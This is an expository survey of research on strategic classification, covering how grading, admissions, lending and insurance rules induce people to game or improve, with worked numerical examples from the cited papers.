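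Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a grading scheme can make studying the best choice. Their evaluator judges a rule by the effort it encourages, not by its accuracy. They quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation, from working more effectively to cheating. Supporters of high-stakes tests want to encourage only three of them.

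### Dividing a budget of effort

In the model, a student has a fixed budget of effort to divide among several activities. An hour of activity j adds an amount αⱼᵢ to feature i, so a student who spends xⱼ hours on each activity j gets

Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + …)

where fᵢ is an increasing function that may have diminishing returns. The student chooses the division that gives the highest grade. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider every monotone rule, meaning that higher marks never lower the grade and there is always some mark whose increase would raise it. A linear rule is a weighted sum of the marks, with no negative weights.

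Since the budget is fixed, students use all of it under any of these rules, and only the ratio between the weights matters. In the Kenyan model, by contrast, doubling every weight would have made people change their habits twice as much.

Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark.

| Weights on test and homework | Grade points from an hour of study | From an hour of cheating | From an hour of copying |
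|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% and 40% | 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 70% and 30% | 2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

Studying is best as long as neither weight is more than twice the other. There is always a quicker way to raise either mark alone, but studying raises both. Kleinberg and Raghavan apply the same reasoning to restaurant rankings. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food brings in both reviews and customers, so a platform that balances the two measures gives the restaurant more reason to improve.

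Rewarding balance between the two marks does not always work. If cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour instead of 3, half an hour of each adds 2.5 to both marks, while an hour of study adds only 2. Any student who studies could then raise both marks by switching, so no monotone rule, however complicated, can make studying the best choice. The teacher would have to make cheating harder or measure something else.

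### If any rule works, a weighted sum works

The general condition depends on how little effort a student needs to replace the activity that the teacher wants. Let κ be the least total effort, in hours, on any mix of activities, that raises every feature at least as much as one hour of that activity. It is never above 1, because an hour of the activity can always replace itself. When cheating and copying each add 3 per hour, a student needs 40 minutes of each to match an hour of study. That is 80 minutes in total, longer than studying, so κ = 1. When they each add 5, the student needs only 24 minutes of each, or 48 in total, so κ = 0.8 and the student can use the other 12 minutes to raise the marks further.

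Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if κ is below 1, no monotone rule can get the student to spend any time on the activity. If κ = 1, some linear rule makes it worthwhile to spend the whole budget on it. (They assume that a student who is indifferent does what the teacher wants.)

The proof that a linear rule is enough uses duality, a theorem that links pairs of optimization problems. The first problem is to find κ, the least effort needed to match an hour of study. The second is to choose weights that make study earn as much as possible, while no activity earns more than one grade point an hour. By duality, the minimum in the first problem equals the maximum in the second. So if κ = 1, there are weights under which study earns one point an hour and nothing earns more. In the example, weights of ¼ on each mark do this, since study earns 1 and cheating and copying each earn ¾. When cheating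 and copying add 5, neither weight can exceed ⅕, so study earns at most 0.8.

With diminishing returns, the teacher divides each weight by the slope of fᵢ at the mark that a full budget of study would produce. The right weights therefore depend on the student's budget and the shape of the returns, but neither affects whether such weights exist.

The theorem also applies when a teacher wants a mix of activities. Whether a rule can bring about the mix depends only on which activities are in it, not on their proportions. But two activities that a rule can encourage separately may be impossible to encourage together. Suppose an hour of French adds 3 to the French mark, an hour of German adds 3 to the German mark, and an hour of exam technique adds 2 to both. A school can get a student to work on French by counting only the French mark, and likewise for German. It cannot get the student to work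 on both, because 45 minutes of exam technique adds as much to each mark as an hour split evenly between the languages. With many activities, finding the best combination that a rule can bring about is NP-hard, though it is easy if the teacher wants only a few of them.

The theorem assumes that the teacher knows how much each activity adds to each mark and that students respond perfectly. It also assumes only one round, so students get no extra reward for learning that would help them in later courses. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass-or-fail decisions, a wider range of costs, and people who may not fully understand the rule.

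### Students with different abilities

Kleinberg and Raghavan considered one student, or a class of identical ones. Alon, Dobson and colleagues (2020), in *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms*, showed that weighted sums may not be enough when students differ. In their example, an hour of study adds 4 to student A's test mark and p to A's homework mark, while it adds p to student B's test mark and 4 to B's homework mark. A can cheat on the homework and B on the test, and an hour of cheating adds 9 to the mark for that work.

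If p = 6, equal weights lead both students to study, because studying earns 10 and cheating earns 9. If p = 4, no weighted sum gets both to study. A will study only if the test counts for at least 1.25 times as much as the homework, and B only if the homework counts for at least 1.25 times as much as the test. But the teacher can grade each student on the lower of their two marks. Cheating never raises A's test mark or B's homework mark, so both study.

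If p = 1, no monotone rule works. When both study, A gets 4 on the test and 1 on the homework, and B gets 1 and 4. If A spends half the time cheating, A gets 2 and 5, which beats B's honest marks on both the test and the homework. To keep A honest, the teacher therefore has to give A's honest marks a higher grade than B's. By the same argument, to keep B honest, the teacher has to give B's honest marks a higher grade than A's, and no rule can do both.

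To keep everyone honest, a rule must give a student a better grade for honest work than any classmate whose honest marks that student could beat by cheating. Alon and colleagues proved that some monotone rule keeps everyone honest unless these requirements form a cycle, as they do for A and B when p = 1. They also constructed classes of any size in which a weighted sum can keep only one student honest, but a more complicated rule keeps them all honest.

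If no rule works for the whole class, finding the monotone rule that works for the most students is NP-hard, even with only two marks. The best weighted sum is easy to find if the number of marks is fixed. A weighted sum is also easier to explain to students, who have to understand the rule before they can respond to it.

### Raising the average

Students may also differ in where they start. *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020) studies people who start with different features but need the same effort to make the same changes. The evaluator wants to raise the average true quality, which is a weighted sum of all features, but sees only some of them. If people are rewarded in proportion to a score, the best rule leaves out the hidden features and keeps the other weights in the same proportions. The evaluator can find this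 rule without knowing anything about the population.

This is no longer true if the evaluator uses a cutoff, because only people just below it respond. Suppose a driver's safety depends equally on attention, training and smooth driving, and an insurer sees only training and smoothness. All drivers have the same level of attention and no training, but their smoothness is spread evenly from −10 to 10. Drivers are willing to change by one unit to get a discount.

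If the insurer gives the discount to everyone with one unit of training, all drivers respond. If it bases the discount on the sum of training and smoothness, each unit of effort improves safety by about 40% more, because drivers work on both. But only about 7% of drivers are close enough to the cutoff to respond, so the average improvement in safety is one twentieth as large as under the training rule. The insurer therefore does better with the training rule, which is less balanced but puts every driver within reach of the cutoff.

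Finding the best cutoff rule is hard because it means trading off the direction in which people move against how many move. Haghtalab and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves at least about a quarter of the greatest possible gain if the data are somewhat noisy and the evaluator has a tool for finding where people are concentrated. In their model, drivers who work on what the insurer can see do not become less attentive, which is less plausible if drivers' time is limited. The model also counts only average quality, not whether the right people get the discount.

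### Removing the criteria that people game

A bank or a university usually cares whether the people it accepts are qualified. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022), in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, look for the rule that accepts as many qualified people as possible without accepting anyone unqualified. In one version, a school offers several ways to earn a diploma, and each student takes the easiest one they can manage, whether or not it involves learning what they need.

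| | Exam | Essay | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | Cost 1, games | Out of reach | Cost 3, learns |
| Student B | Cost 2, learns | Cost 3, games | Cost 4, learns |
| Student C | Out of reach | Cost 1, learns | Out of reach |

The algorithm starts with every option, removes any that someone games, and repeats until nobody games the options that remain. Here, A games the exam, so the school drops it. B had been learning for the exam but now games the essay instead, so the school drops the essay too. A and B then do the project and learn, while C gets no diploma.

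C's loss is unavoidable if the school will not accept any gaming. When A games the exam, A does so because it takes the least effort of the options on the list. That would still be true if the school removed other options, so A would also game the exam under any smaller list that includes it. The same argument applies to every option that the algorithm removes. The final list therefore contains every option in any gaming-free list, and no gaming-free list leads to more qualified graduates than the final list does.

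The school does not need to know the table. It can offer all the options to a batch of students, test the graduates, drop an option that someone gamed, and try again with a new batch. With ten options, about 1,060 students are enough to give a 95% probability of finding a list that at most 5% of students game and that brings the share of qualified graduates within 5 percentage points of the best possible. But if the school is willing to accept a fixed number of unqualified graduates in exchange for a larger number of qualified ones, finding the best list is NP-hard.

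Ahmadi and colleagues also study linear cutoffs, where each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit to change. Everyone who responds changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of effort. If that change is real improvement, the evaluator can publish the true standard and get the best possible result. If it is gaming, the evaluator can raise the cutoff by the most that gaming can add to a score. This sorts everyone correctly, as the college's mark of 60 does in the example of the hundred applicants, but nobody improves.

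The evaluator could instead shift weight to a feature that people can really improve. Suppose the true standard weights two features equally, but changing the gameable one takes half as much effort. Doubling the weight on the other feature makes improving it as worthwhile as gaming. The published rule then differs from the true standard, so some people who score low on the gameable feature can pass before they are qualified, and some qualified people who score high on it may fail.

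### When nobody knows which changes are real

All of these methods require the evaluator to know which changes are gaming. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, avoid this requirement by treating every change as partly real. In their model, someone who changes their features has the same chance of being qualified as people who had those features originally, so they may become qualified or may only look better.

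Suppose the chance that each of the hundred college applicants is qualified rises smoothly with their score, from 27% at 45 to 50% at 50 and 73% at 55. The formula is 1/(1 + e^(−(x − 50)/5)), where x is the score. As before, applicants can gain up to ten points.

| Pass mark | Expected errors | Expected number who become qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 50, best if nobody responds | 9.3 | 2.4 |
| 59, best in this model | 5.0 | 2.0 |
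| 60, best if all changes are gaming | 5.1 | 1.8 |

Shrivastava and colleagues proved that, for a single score, the best cutoff always lies between the one set by ignoring responses and the one set as if they were all gaming. For linear rules with several features, they proved that the best rule designed for gaming alone makes no more errors than the best rule designed for no response. They recommend the rule designed for gaming when the evaluator cannot estimate how features affect people's chances. This helps avoid errors, but in this example fewer people become qualified under the higher mark.

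They tested four methods on real records, with simulated responses. The table gives the percentage of wrong decisions after people responded:

| Data | Ordinary method | Method that expects gaming | Method that expects improvement | *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 62.4 | 15.5 | 15.8 | 17.9 |
| ACS Income | 40.6 | 19.5 | 6.4 | 36.1 |
| HELOC (credit) | 38.9 | 32.5 | 22.0 | 25.7 |
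| Law School | 5.3 | 30.1 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

The last method assumes that what people can improve does not depend on the rule, so it was designed for a somewhat different problem. On the law school data, the method that accounts for gaming did much worse than the ordinary method. The theorem compares the best possible rules, and a rule trained on real data may be much worse than the best possible one.

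The simulation also generated people's new labels with the kind of formula that the model assumes. In reality, a feature may be correlated with the label without causing it, as open-source contributions may be in Miller and colleagues' hiring example. The model would still predict that people become more skilled when they start contributing. An evaluator therefore has to find out what causes the label before relying on the model.

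### When effort may not pay off

In the models so far, people know whether a change will get them accepted. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, assume that manipulation and improvement both raise a score by a random amount. Improvement always makes a person qualified, but their score may still be too low for acceptance. Improvement takes more effort than manipulation and tends to raise the score more.

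Suppose acceptance is worth 1. Manipulation costs 0.1 and adds between 0 and 10 points, with every amount equally likely. Improvement costs 0.3 and adds between 5 and 15 points, also with every amount equally likely. Someone one point below the cutoff has a 90% chance of getting in by manipulating, for an expected net gain of 0.8. Improving would certainly work, but the net gain is only 0.7, so this person manipulates. Someone four points below would gain 0.5 by manipulating and 0.7 by improving, so this person improves. Beyond 12 points, neither is worth the cost. If improvement cost 0.7, everyone who responded would manipulate. With other costs and odds, people far from the cutoff may manipulate while those in the middle improve, but those closest to it always manipulate.

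Raising the cutoff by three points would therefore lead the person who was one point short to improve instead of manipulate. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh proved that, under certain conditions, a firm that anticipates responses sets a higher cutoff than one that does not, and that more people improve as a result. Manipulation falls among unqualified people but rises among qualified people. The firm maximizes only its own profit, so the extra improvement is a side effect.

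A higher cutoff also puts improvement out of reach for some people. Someone 11 points short of the old cutoff would have improved, but gives up when the new one leaves them 14 points short. The proof rules this out by assuming that unqualified people's scores lie within a fairly narrow range, so that the higher cutoff leaves them all close enough to improve. Without such a condition, a higher cutoff can reduce improvement, as the mark of 60 did when the hundred applicants could learn.

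## A published admissions formula: learning what causes success

The teacher in the previous section knew how much each activity taught, but a college usually has only records of past students. Those records don't show whether results would improve if applicants raised their grades or test scores. Miller and colleagues proved that a college can't reliably design rules that reward improvement without also being able to work out what causes what.

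### Why good incentives need causal knowledge

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly affects. In Miller and colleagues' hiring example, an arrow connects open-source contributions and programming skill, but the company doesn't know which way it points. Suppose the company has a method for designing incentives. The method takes the company's records and the cost of every change, and either returns a rule that raises the average label or correctly reports that none exists. The company can use it to find the direction of the arrow:

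1. It makes skill the label.
2. It tells the method that changing contributions is free and that any other change costs more than a good decision is worth.
3. If contributions cause skill, some rule gets people to contribute in a way that raises their skill, and the method returns one. If skill causes contributions, nothing people do to their contributions affects their skill, and the method reports failure.

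Asking one such question for each pair of connected factors gives the direction of every arrow. Records alone generally can't determine these directions, so no method that uses only records can always design good incentives. The proof assumes that some change to a cause raises its effect on average. This assumption fails if, for example, contributing makes half of people better programmers and the other half equally worse, and nobody can tell the two halves apart.

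Miller and colleagues proved a similar result about costs. Some earlier work assumes that the more a change raises the label, the more it costs, and that a change that doesn't raise the label costs nothing. An evaluator has to know which changes raise the label before writing down such a cost function.

The authors add that these are "not hardness results per se". Causes may be easy to discover with an experiment, and a college runs such an experiment when it publishes a formula and watches what applicants do.

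### Three aims and three sets of weights

In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) used such experiments to get around the result. Their evaluator publishes a linear formula that predicts a numerical outcome, and the features people change may affect that outcome. They distinguish three aims the evaluator may have: the best average outcome after people respond, the most accurate predictions of those outcomes, or the true coefficients, which measure how much each feature changes the outcome when everything else stays the same.

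These aims can require different formulas. Suppose a student's college result equals their school grade plus the support they get at home, which the college cannot see. The student's test score has no effect on the result, but it exactly matches support at home before anyone responds to the formula. Grades are unrelated to support at home. A unit of schoolwork raises the grade by 1. A unit of test preparation raises both the test score and the grade by 1, because the material overlaps. Doing *a* units of schoolwork and *b* units of test preparation takes ½(*a*² + *b*²) units of effort.

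If the formula puts weight g on the grade and t on the test, applicants do g units of schoolwork and g + t units of preparation. Their grades rise by 2g + t and their test scores by g + t.

| Aim | Best weights on grade and test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| True coefficients | 1 and 0 | Only the grade affects the result |
| Best outcomes | 0.89 and 0.45 | Grades rise by 2g + t |
| Accurate prediction | 1 and 1, minus a constant of 2 | The test score reveals support at home |

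Larger weights always bring more effort, so when Shavit and colleagues look for the formula with the best outcomes, they compare only formulas whose squared weights add up to at most 1. Under that limit, the weights in the second row raise the average grade, and so the average result, by 2.24, while weights of 1 and 0 raise it by 2.

With weights of 1 and 1, every grade rises by 3 and every test score by 2. Predictions rise by 5 but results rise by only 3, so the college subtracts 2 from each prediction and makes no errors. This works because everyone responds alike. If only half of the applicants respond, no single constant corrects every prediction. If grades and support at home each have a variance of 1, the best weights for prediction then fall to about 0.71 and 0.76.

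Rewarding a test score can improve results even when the score itself has no effect on them, because preparing for the test also raises grades. Miller and colleagues give a similar example in which a rule uses only a non-causal feature and people still improve, because changing that feature is easier if they change a cause along with it. Rewarding a feature that does improve the outcome can also make outcomes worse. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, having a motorcycle licence slightly reduces a driver's expected accident costs, but learning to ride makes people more reckless, so an insurer that rewards the licence gets more accidents. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether a rule encourages improvement just by checking whether its features are causes.

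Shavit and colleagues' own formula for the best outcomes does not, in general, support their claim that the true coefficients serve all three aims when the evaluator can see every cause. If the college in the example could see support at home, the true coefficients would predict perfectly, but weighting grades and tests two to one would still raise results the most. The true coefficients maximize the improvement in results minus the cost of applicants' effort.

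A college can find the weights that produce the best outcomes without knowing how effort changes applicants' features or which features are hidden. It first publishes a formula with every weight set to 0, then one with a weight of 1 on the grade alone, then one with a weight of 1 on the test alone. Average outcomes are 2 higher under the second formula than under the first, and 1 higher under the third, so the best weight on the grade is twice the best weight on the test. With d features this takes d + 1 rounds, or one round if the college gives different formulas to different groups of applicants. Predictions are poor during the trial, and the college has to wait for each group's outcomes. Shavit and colleagues therefore recommend their methods where outcomes arrive quickly, as with short-term creditworthiness, and not for long-term professional success.

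### When refitting finds the causes

Ordinary retraining is sometimes enough to learn what causes success. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) models a college that regularly refits its formula by least squares to all its data. Each applicant works only on the feature that raises their score most for the effort. The college can recover each feature's true effect on results if no hidden trait affects both the features and the results.

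In one example from the research literature, grades and the make of the parents' car both predict success at university, but only grades cause it. Suppose the two match exactly in the old records. A formula with weights of 0.4 on grades and 0.6 on the car then fits those records as well as one with weights of 1 and 0, or any other pair that adds up to 1. If the university publishes the weights 0.4 and 0.6, applicants rent expensive cars for the visit day, some more expensive than others. Cars and grades no longer match, and only grades still predict success, so the university shifts weight from cars to grades when it next refits the formula.

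The college learns only about features that people change. Suppose the true weights on two features are 1 and 2, and everybody starts with zero on both. If the first formula favours the first feature, everyone works on that one, and the college learns that its weight is 1 but learns nothing about the second. If the college then follows the common practice of choosing the smallest weights among formulas that fit equally well, it publishes weights of 1 and 0. Applicants keep working on the first feature, and the college never discovers that the second matters twice as much. Bechavod and colleagues fix this by choosing a formula that puts a large weight on an untested feature so that people work on it, although this means the college publishes a weight for which it has no evidence.

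The method also requires the changes to be real. Bechavod and colleagues point out that cheating on an exam doesn't show which features matter, and neither do the changes in phone use in Kenya.

Hidden traits are a more common obstacle. In the earlier example, everyone responds to a given formula by the same amount, so refitting on each year's data always gives the college weights of 1 and 1. Support at home still makes the test score look as useful as the grade.

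### The published weights as an instrument

*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) shows how to recover the true coefficients despite hidden traits. It uses the published weights as an instrument, a tool economists often use to separate cause from correlation. An instrument changes a feature, affects the outcome only through that feature, and is unrelated to people's hidden traits. The published weights change what applicants work on, and they are unrelated to applicants' hidden traits if the college chooses them independently of who applies, for instance at random.

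With one feature, the derivation takes a few lines. Let b be an applicant's feature before responding, θ the published weight and Ω the response to each unit of weight. Let θ* be the true coefficient and o the effect of everything hidden. Then

x = b + Ωθ

y = θ*x + o = (θ*b + o) + θ*Ωθ

Applicants from better-off homes tend to have both a higher b and a higher o, so a regression of the outcome y on the feature x attributes some of the effect of their background to the feature. The weight θ is unrelated to b and o, so regressions on θ avoid this bias. Regressing the feature on the weight gives the slope Ω, and regressing the outcome on the weight gives θ*Ω. Dividing the second slope by the first gives θ*.

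With several features, Ω becomes a matrix and the division becomes multiplication by its inverse. The college from the earlier example could publish three formulas in random order:

| Weights on grade and test | Rise in average grade | Rise in average test score | Rise in average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 and 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Switching from the first formula to the second raises grades by 2, test scores by 1 and results by 2. Switching from the first to the third raises all three by 1. If a point on the grade adds p to the result and a point on the test adds q, then 2p + q = 2 and p + q = 1. The only solution is p = 1 and q = 0, which are the true coefficients. The data from any one formula alone would give p = 1 and q = 1.

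Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated admissions. They started from a dataset of 1,000 real students. Ordinary least squares on that data gives a weight of 0.0015 to each SAT point and about 0.59 to each point of high school grade average. They then generated new data in which the SAT had no effect on college grades and high school grades had an effect of 0.5. Disadvantaged applicants started with lower scores and college grades, and needed more effort to improve.

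Over 5,000 rounds with one applicant each, the least-squares estimate of how much 100 more SAT points would raise the college grade average stayed at about 0.05. The two-stage estimate approached the true value of zero, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of applicants. The simulation shows that the method can remove this kind of bias, but it isn't evidence about the real SAT, because the simulation assumes that effect is zero.

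### What the college needs to get right

The formulas have to vary enough for the college to learn from them. Harris and colleagues' bound on the error is proportional to 1/(σ²√T), where σ² is the variance of each weight and T is the number of applicants. By this bound, a college that halves the standard deviation of its weights needs sixteen times as many applicants for the same accuracy. The bound is pessimistic, and the usual large-sample formula for one feature suggests four times as many. Small random changes to a formula are fairer to applicants, but the college learns less from them. Harris and colleagues have in mind universities that admit people on a rolling basis and can change their formula often. A university that publishes one formula a year would have only ten to compare after a decade, and applicants might have changed for other reasons in the meantime.

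Harris and colleagues also assume that applicants know the formula and respond to it rationally, with quadratic costs. Podimata calls the common assumption of full information "far from the truth". But estimating the true coefficients may not require such strong assumptions. If applicants respond only two-thirds as much as the theory predicts, grades and results both rise by two-thirds as much, so the ratio between them is unchanged. The estimate becomes unreliable when applicants hardly notice that the weights have changed, because the college is then dividing one tiny, noisy difference by another.

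Linearity matters more, because if the first ten points on a grade help more than the next ten, the method gives some average of the two effects, which may not apply to a new formula. People may also find it harder to respond to a complicated rule. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) therefore models people who judge a non-linear rule only by its slope at their current position, and compares their responses with those that language models suggest.

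The instrument fails if effort changes a hidden trait that affects outcomes. In Shavit and colleagues' insurance example, people who buy a new car also drive more carefully to protect it. An insurer that varied the reward for owning a new car would see fewer accidents when the reward was high, and would wrongly attribute the drop to the car instead of the careful driving. Harris and colleagues assume that hidden traits are fixed, which they consider reasonable for socioeconomic background but less so for driving habits. Cheating causes the opposite error, making the estimated effect too small. If half of the rise in grades came from cheating, a true effect of 0.5 would be estimated as 0.25.

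Real colleges also see later outcomes only for the people they admit. *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2023) shows that this undermines the earlier results. If a college puts more weight on grades, it admits more people with good grades and little support at home. The hidden traits of the admitted students then change with the formula, so the formula no longer works as an instrument for that group. The paper gives conditions under which a single college can correct for this.

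A college that selects its students and cares only about their results has to balance admitting people who would do well anyway against encouraging applicants to improve. In the earlier example, weights of 1 and 1 would pick the best people, while weights in a ratio of 2 to 1 would encourage the most improvement. Vo and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the best formula adds a set of weights for selection to a set for encouraging improvement. The formula's predictions are wrong for individual applicants, and some applicants have a lower chance of admission than their true prospects would justify.

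If several colleges publish formulas, applicants respond to all of them at once and each accepts at most one offer. No college can then work out what causes success from its own data alone. Vo and colleagues propose a protocol that all the colleges would have to follow together, and conclude that this would require a regulator.

### Two shifts in yes-or-no decisions

In regression, the college could add up changes in grades and results. A college that only accepts or rejects has to predict which applicants will be qualified after they respond to the formula. Horowitz and Rosenfeld distinguish between shifts in features and shifts in labels. Both can occur in their most general case, which has a causal feature (like the grade), a non-causal feature (like the test score) and a hidden trait (like support at home).

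Once applicants have responded, their new grade affects whether they are qualified, but their old test score is the better guide to their support at home. The college would like to use both, but it never sees them together. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's method reconstructs the old score by working out which starting points would have led someone to their current features, then averaging over those starting points, weighted by how common each was in the original population.

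More data cannot separate applicants who end up with the same features, such as the eleven with a score of 50. But it can help when the college is unsure what happens to people with unusually high grades because few applicants had them before. The method therefore favours rules that lead people into regions with little data, so that the college can learn from their results. In one synthetic test, no straight boundary could separate the two classes, and the method could not improve without this exploration. With exploration, accuracy reached 100%, because the rule led one group of unqualified people to a region where they became qualified.

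Horowitz and Rosenfeld also ran tests on card fraud and spam data. They trained a function on the real labels to generate new ones, and simulated people's responses.

| Method | Accuracy on card fraud (%) | Average benefit minus cost to people | Accuracy on spam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 66.7 | 0.25 | 75.4 |
| Expects only gaming | 78.4 | −0.16 | 84.0 |
| Accounts for both shifts, with exploration | 87.8 | −0.65 | 92.7 |

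On the card fraud data, the last method gained accuracy by getting people to improve. About 14% went from an unfavourable label to a favourable one, compared with under 2% for the method that expects only gaming. But more people moved, and the effort of moving left them worse off on average than under either of the other methods, despite the improved labels.

For the spam data, the researchers made one feature helpful up to a point and harmful beyond it. The method that accounts only for gaming led people past that point, and 7.2% of them went from a favourable label to an unfavourable one. Because the method assumes that labels never change, it missed this harm and gave an estimated accuracy of 91.2%, when the true figure was 84.0%. The linear model of Shrivastava and colleagues would also miss the harm, since it assumes that each feature always affects people's chances in the same direction.

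The method needs someone to say in advance which features are causes. When Horowitz and Rosenfeld deliberately mislabelled some features, its accuracy fell slowly. Even with every feature mislabelled, it did about as well as the method that expects only gaming, or better. Leaving the same features out instead made accuracy fall much faster. In these tests, guessing whether an uncertain feature was a cause worked better than dropping it.

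### When causes alone are enough

Sometimes, though, a rule that uses only causes makes no errors. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves this for cases where hidden traits matter only within a limited range.

Suppose everyone with a grade of at least 60 will succeed at college, and everyone below 50 will fail. Between the two, success depends on support at home, which the college can't see. On the old records, any pass mark makes some errors in that range. Now suppose applicants can learn enough to gain ten points, and the college sets a pass mark of 60. Everyone from 50 to 59 reaches 60 and succeeds, whatever their support at home. Everyone below 50 stays where they are and would have failed, so the college makes no errors.

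The same mark still works if applicants are willing to do more. If they can gain 15 points, those who start at 45 to 49 also reach 60 and succeed. In the earlier example, where the hundred applicants were only gaming, five unqualified people would have got in with a mark of 60 if applicants could gain 15 points. But if applicants here could gain only five points, those from 50 to 54 would give up, and the college would reject some who would have succeeded.

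A rule that also rewarded a test score with no effect on success could lead applicants to spend effort on the test instead, and some would get in and fail. When hidden traits matter at every grade, leaving out the test score loses information about those traits, but using it risks larger errors once people respond. Góis and colleagues show that the error of a rule based only on causes stays bounded, but it may still be higher than that of a rule using all features if people respond only a little.

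Góis and colleagues considered what happens to people after the decision. Someone who games the rule to get a loan may later default and be worse off for it. They show that, when such long-term consequences count, people can be better off with a lender that anticipates their responses than with one that doesn't.

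## A fixed number of places: when only rank counts

In most of the examples so far, a college could admit everyone who met its standard. But a selective college has a fixed number of places, so an applicant's chances depend on how many others score higher. Coaching that lifts one applicant above the cutoff pushes another below it. Applicants therefore have to consider how others will respond to the rule, as well as the rule itself.

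Liu, Garg and Borgs (2022), in *Strategic ranking*, introduced this version of the game. Each applicant starts with a rank and chooses how much effort to make. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) summarises how the two combine:

score = g(effort) × f(initial rank)

Both f and g are increasing. The college sorts applicants by score and attaches a reward, such as a chance of admission, to each final rank. The chances have to add up to the number of places. In equilibrium, nobody would gain by changing their own effort while everyone else's stays the same.

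### How competition sets the cut-off

This example uses the same hundred applicants as before. Those at 50 or above are qualified, coaching costs 1 per point, and admission is worth 10.5. (Coaching adds points and the formula multiplies, but taking exponentials turns a sum into a product without changing anyone's rank.) The college now announces only that it will admit the best 50. We also assume that thousands of people have each score, so nobody can move the cut-off alone, and we treat the numbers of applicants and places as percentages.

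If nobody took any coaching, the cut-off would be 50. But everyone from 40 to 49 could reach 50 with coaching, and then 60% of applicants would be competing for places for 50%. To be safe, applicants have to aim higher. With coaching, 55% of applicants can reach 55, exactly 50% can reach 60, and only 49% can reach 61, which would leave places empty. The cut-off therefore settles at 60. A college planning for gaming would have chosen the same cut-off in the original example, but here the college doesn't need to know what coaching costs.

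The same people get in as would have without coaching. Per hundred applicants, those who start between 50 and 59 pay for a total of 55 points just to keep their places. They would all be better off if everyone agreed not to take coaching, but this would be hard to enforce, because an applicant at 45 could then take a place by gaining six points.

The applicant who only just gets in makes the most effort. They are willing to put in almost as much effort as admission is worth to them, which determines the score everyone else has to reach.

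With only a hundred people, the outcome would not settle like this. Once the applicant at 49 gave up, the applicant at 50 could also stop taking coaching and still come fiftieth. The applicant at 49 would then have a reason to try again.

Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, point out that the order of applicants stays the same in Liu and colleagues' model because everyone is equally able to change their features. If reaching a certain score is worthwhile for one applicant, it is also worthwhile for anyone who started higher, since they have less far to go. Applicants therefore spend effort competing without changing whom the college chooses.

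### Adding chance to the reward

A college can reduce this effort by making admission depend less sharply on rank. Liu and colleagues compare reward schemes that rise in steps, including some that give everyone in a range of ranks the same chance of a place. They study the tradeoffs these schemes create between the interests of applicants, the school and society.

Suppose the college holds a lottery for its 50 places among the top 80 applicants. Each has a 62.5% chance, which is worth about 6.6, so nobody will raise their score by more than six points. The cut-off for entering the lottery settles at 26, and the people who started between 20 and 25 raise their scores by a total of 21 points. The table compares this with some other designs for the same hundred applicants.

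| Who gets the 50 places | Points gained through coaching | Average final score of those admitted | Unqualified people admitted, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 50 | 55 | 75.6 | 0 |
| The top 40, plus half of the next 20 by lottery | 30 | 74.0 | 5 |
| A lottery among the top 60 | 36 | 70.1 | 8.3 |
| A lottery among the top 80 | 21 | 59.8 | 18.8 |
| A lottery among everyone | 0 | 49.5 | 25 |

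The 50 places are worth the same in total whoever gets them, so applicants as a group gain whatever they save on coaching. The college loses because it admits more unqualified people. If coaching teaches nothing, society also benefits from the saving but is harmed by the worse selection. If the effort is real learning, more of it may benefit society, even when it comes from rejected applicants.

The second design in the table is a better lottery than one among the top 60, because it requires less coaching and admits fewer unqualified people. Its reward rises in two small steps, at ranks 60 and 40, instead of one large one. A step half as high makes half as many people climb, and they climb half as far, so each small step causes about a quarter as much effort as a full one.

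Liu and colleagues found that randomisation can also reduce inequality between groups with different resources. Their model multiplies one group's scores by a constant greater than 1, which in this example amounts to adding a fixed number of points. Suppose half of the applicants at every level went to well-resourced schools that add ten points to their scores without making them more able. If the college takes the top half of all applicants, it admits 55% of the well-resourced group and 45% of the other. The cut-off rises to 65, and after subtracting the cost of coaching, the well-resourced group is better off by 1.05 per person.

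With a lottery among the top 80%, the college admits 53% of the first group and 47% of the second, and the difference in welfare falls to 0.66. An applicant from the second group now has some chance of a place with an initial score of 25, instead of needing 55. But a lottery makes all differences in scores matter less, including those that reflect ability, so the share of applicants who are unqualified and get in rises from 2.5% to almost 19%.

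Groups can also end up with different results even when their scores are equally reliable and their effort equally productive. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, study two groups that differ only in how much they expect to gain from being selected, for example because one expects lower pay afterwards. Suppose the groups are the same size and everyone starts at zero. The value of a place is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one group, and between 0 and 0.8 in the other. People try for a place if it is worth more to them than the effort required.

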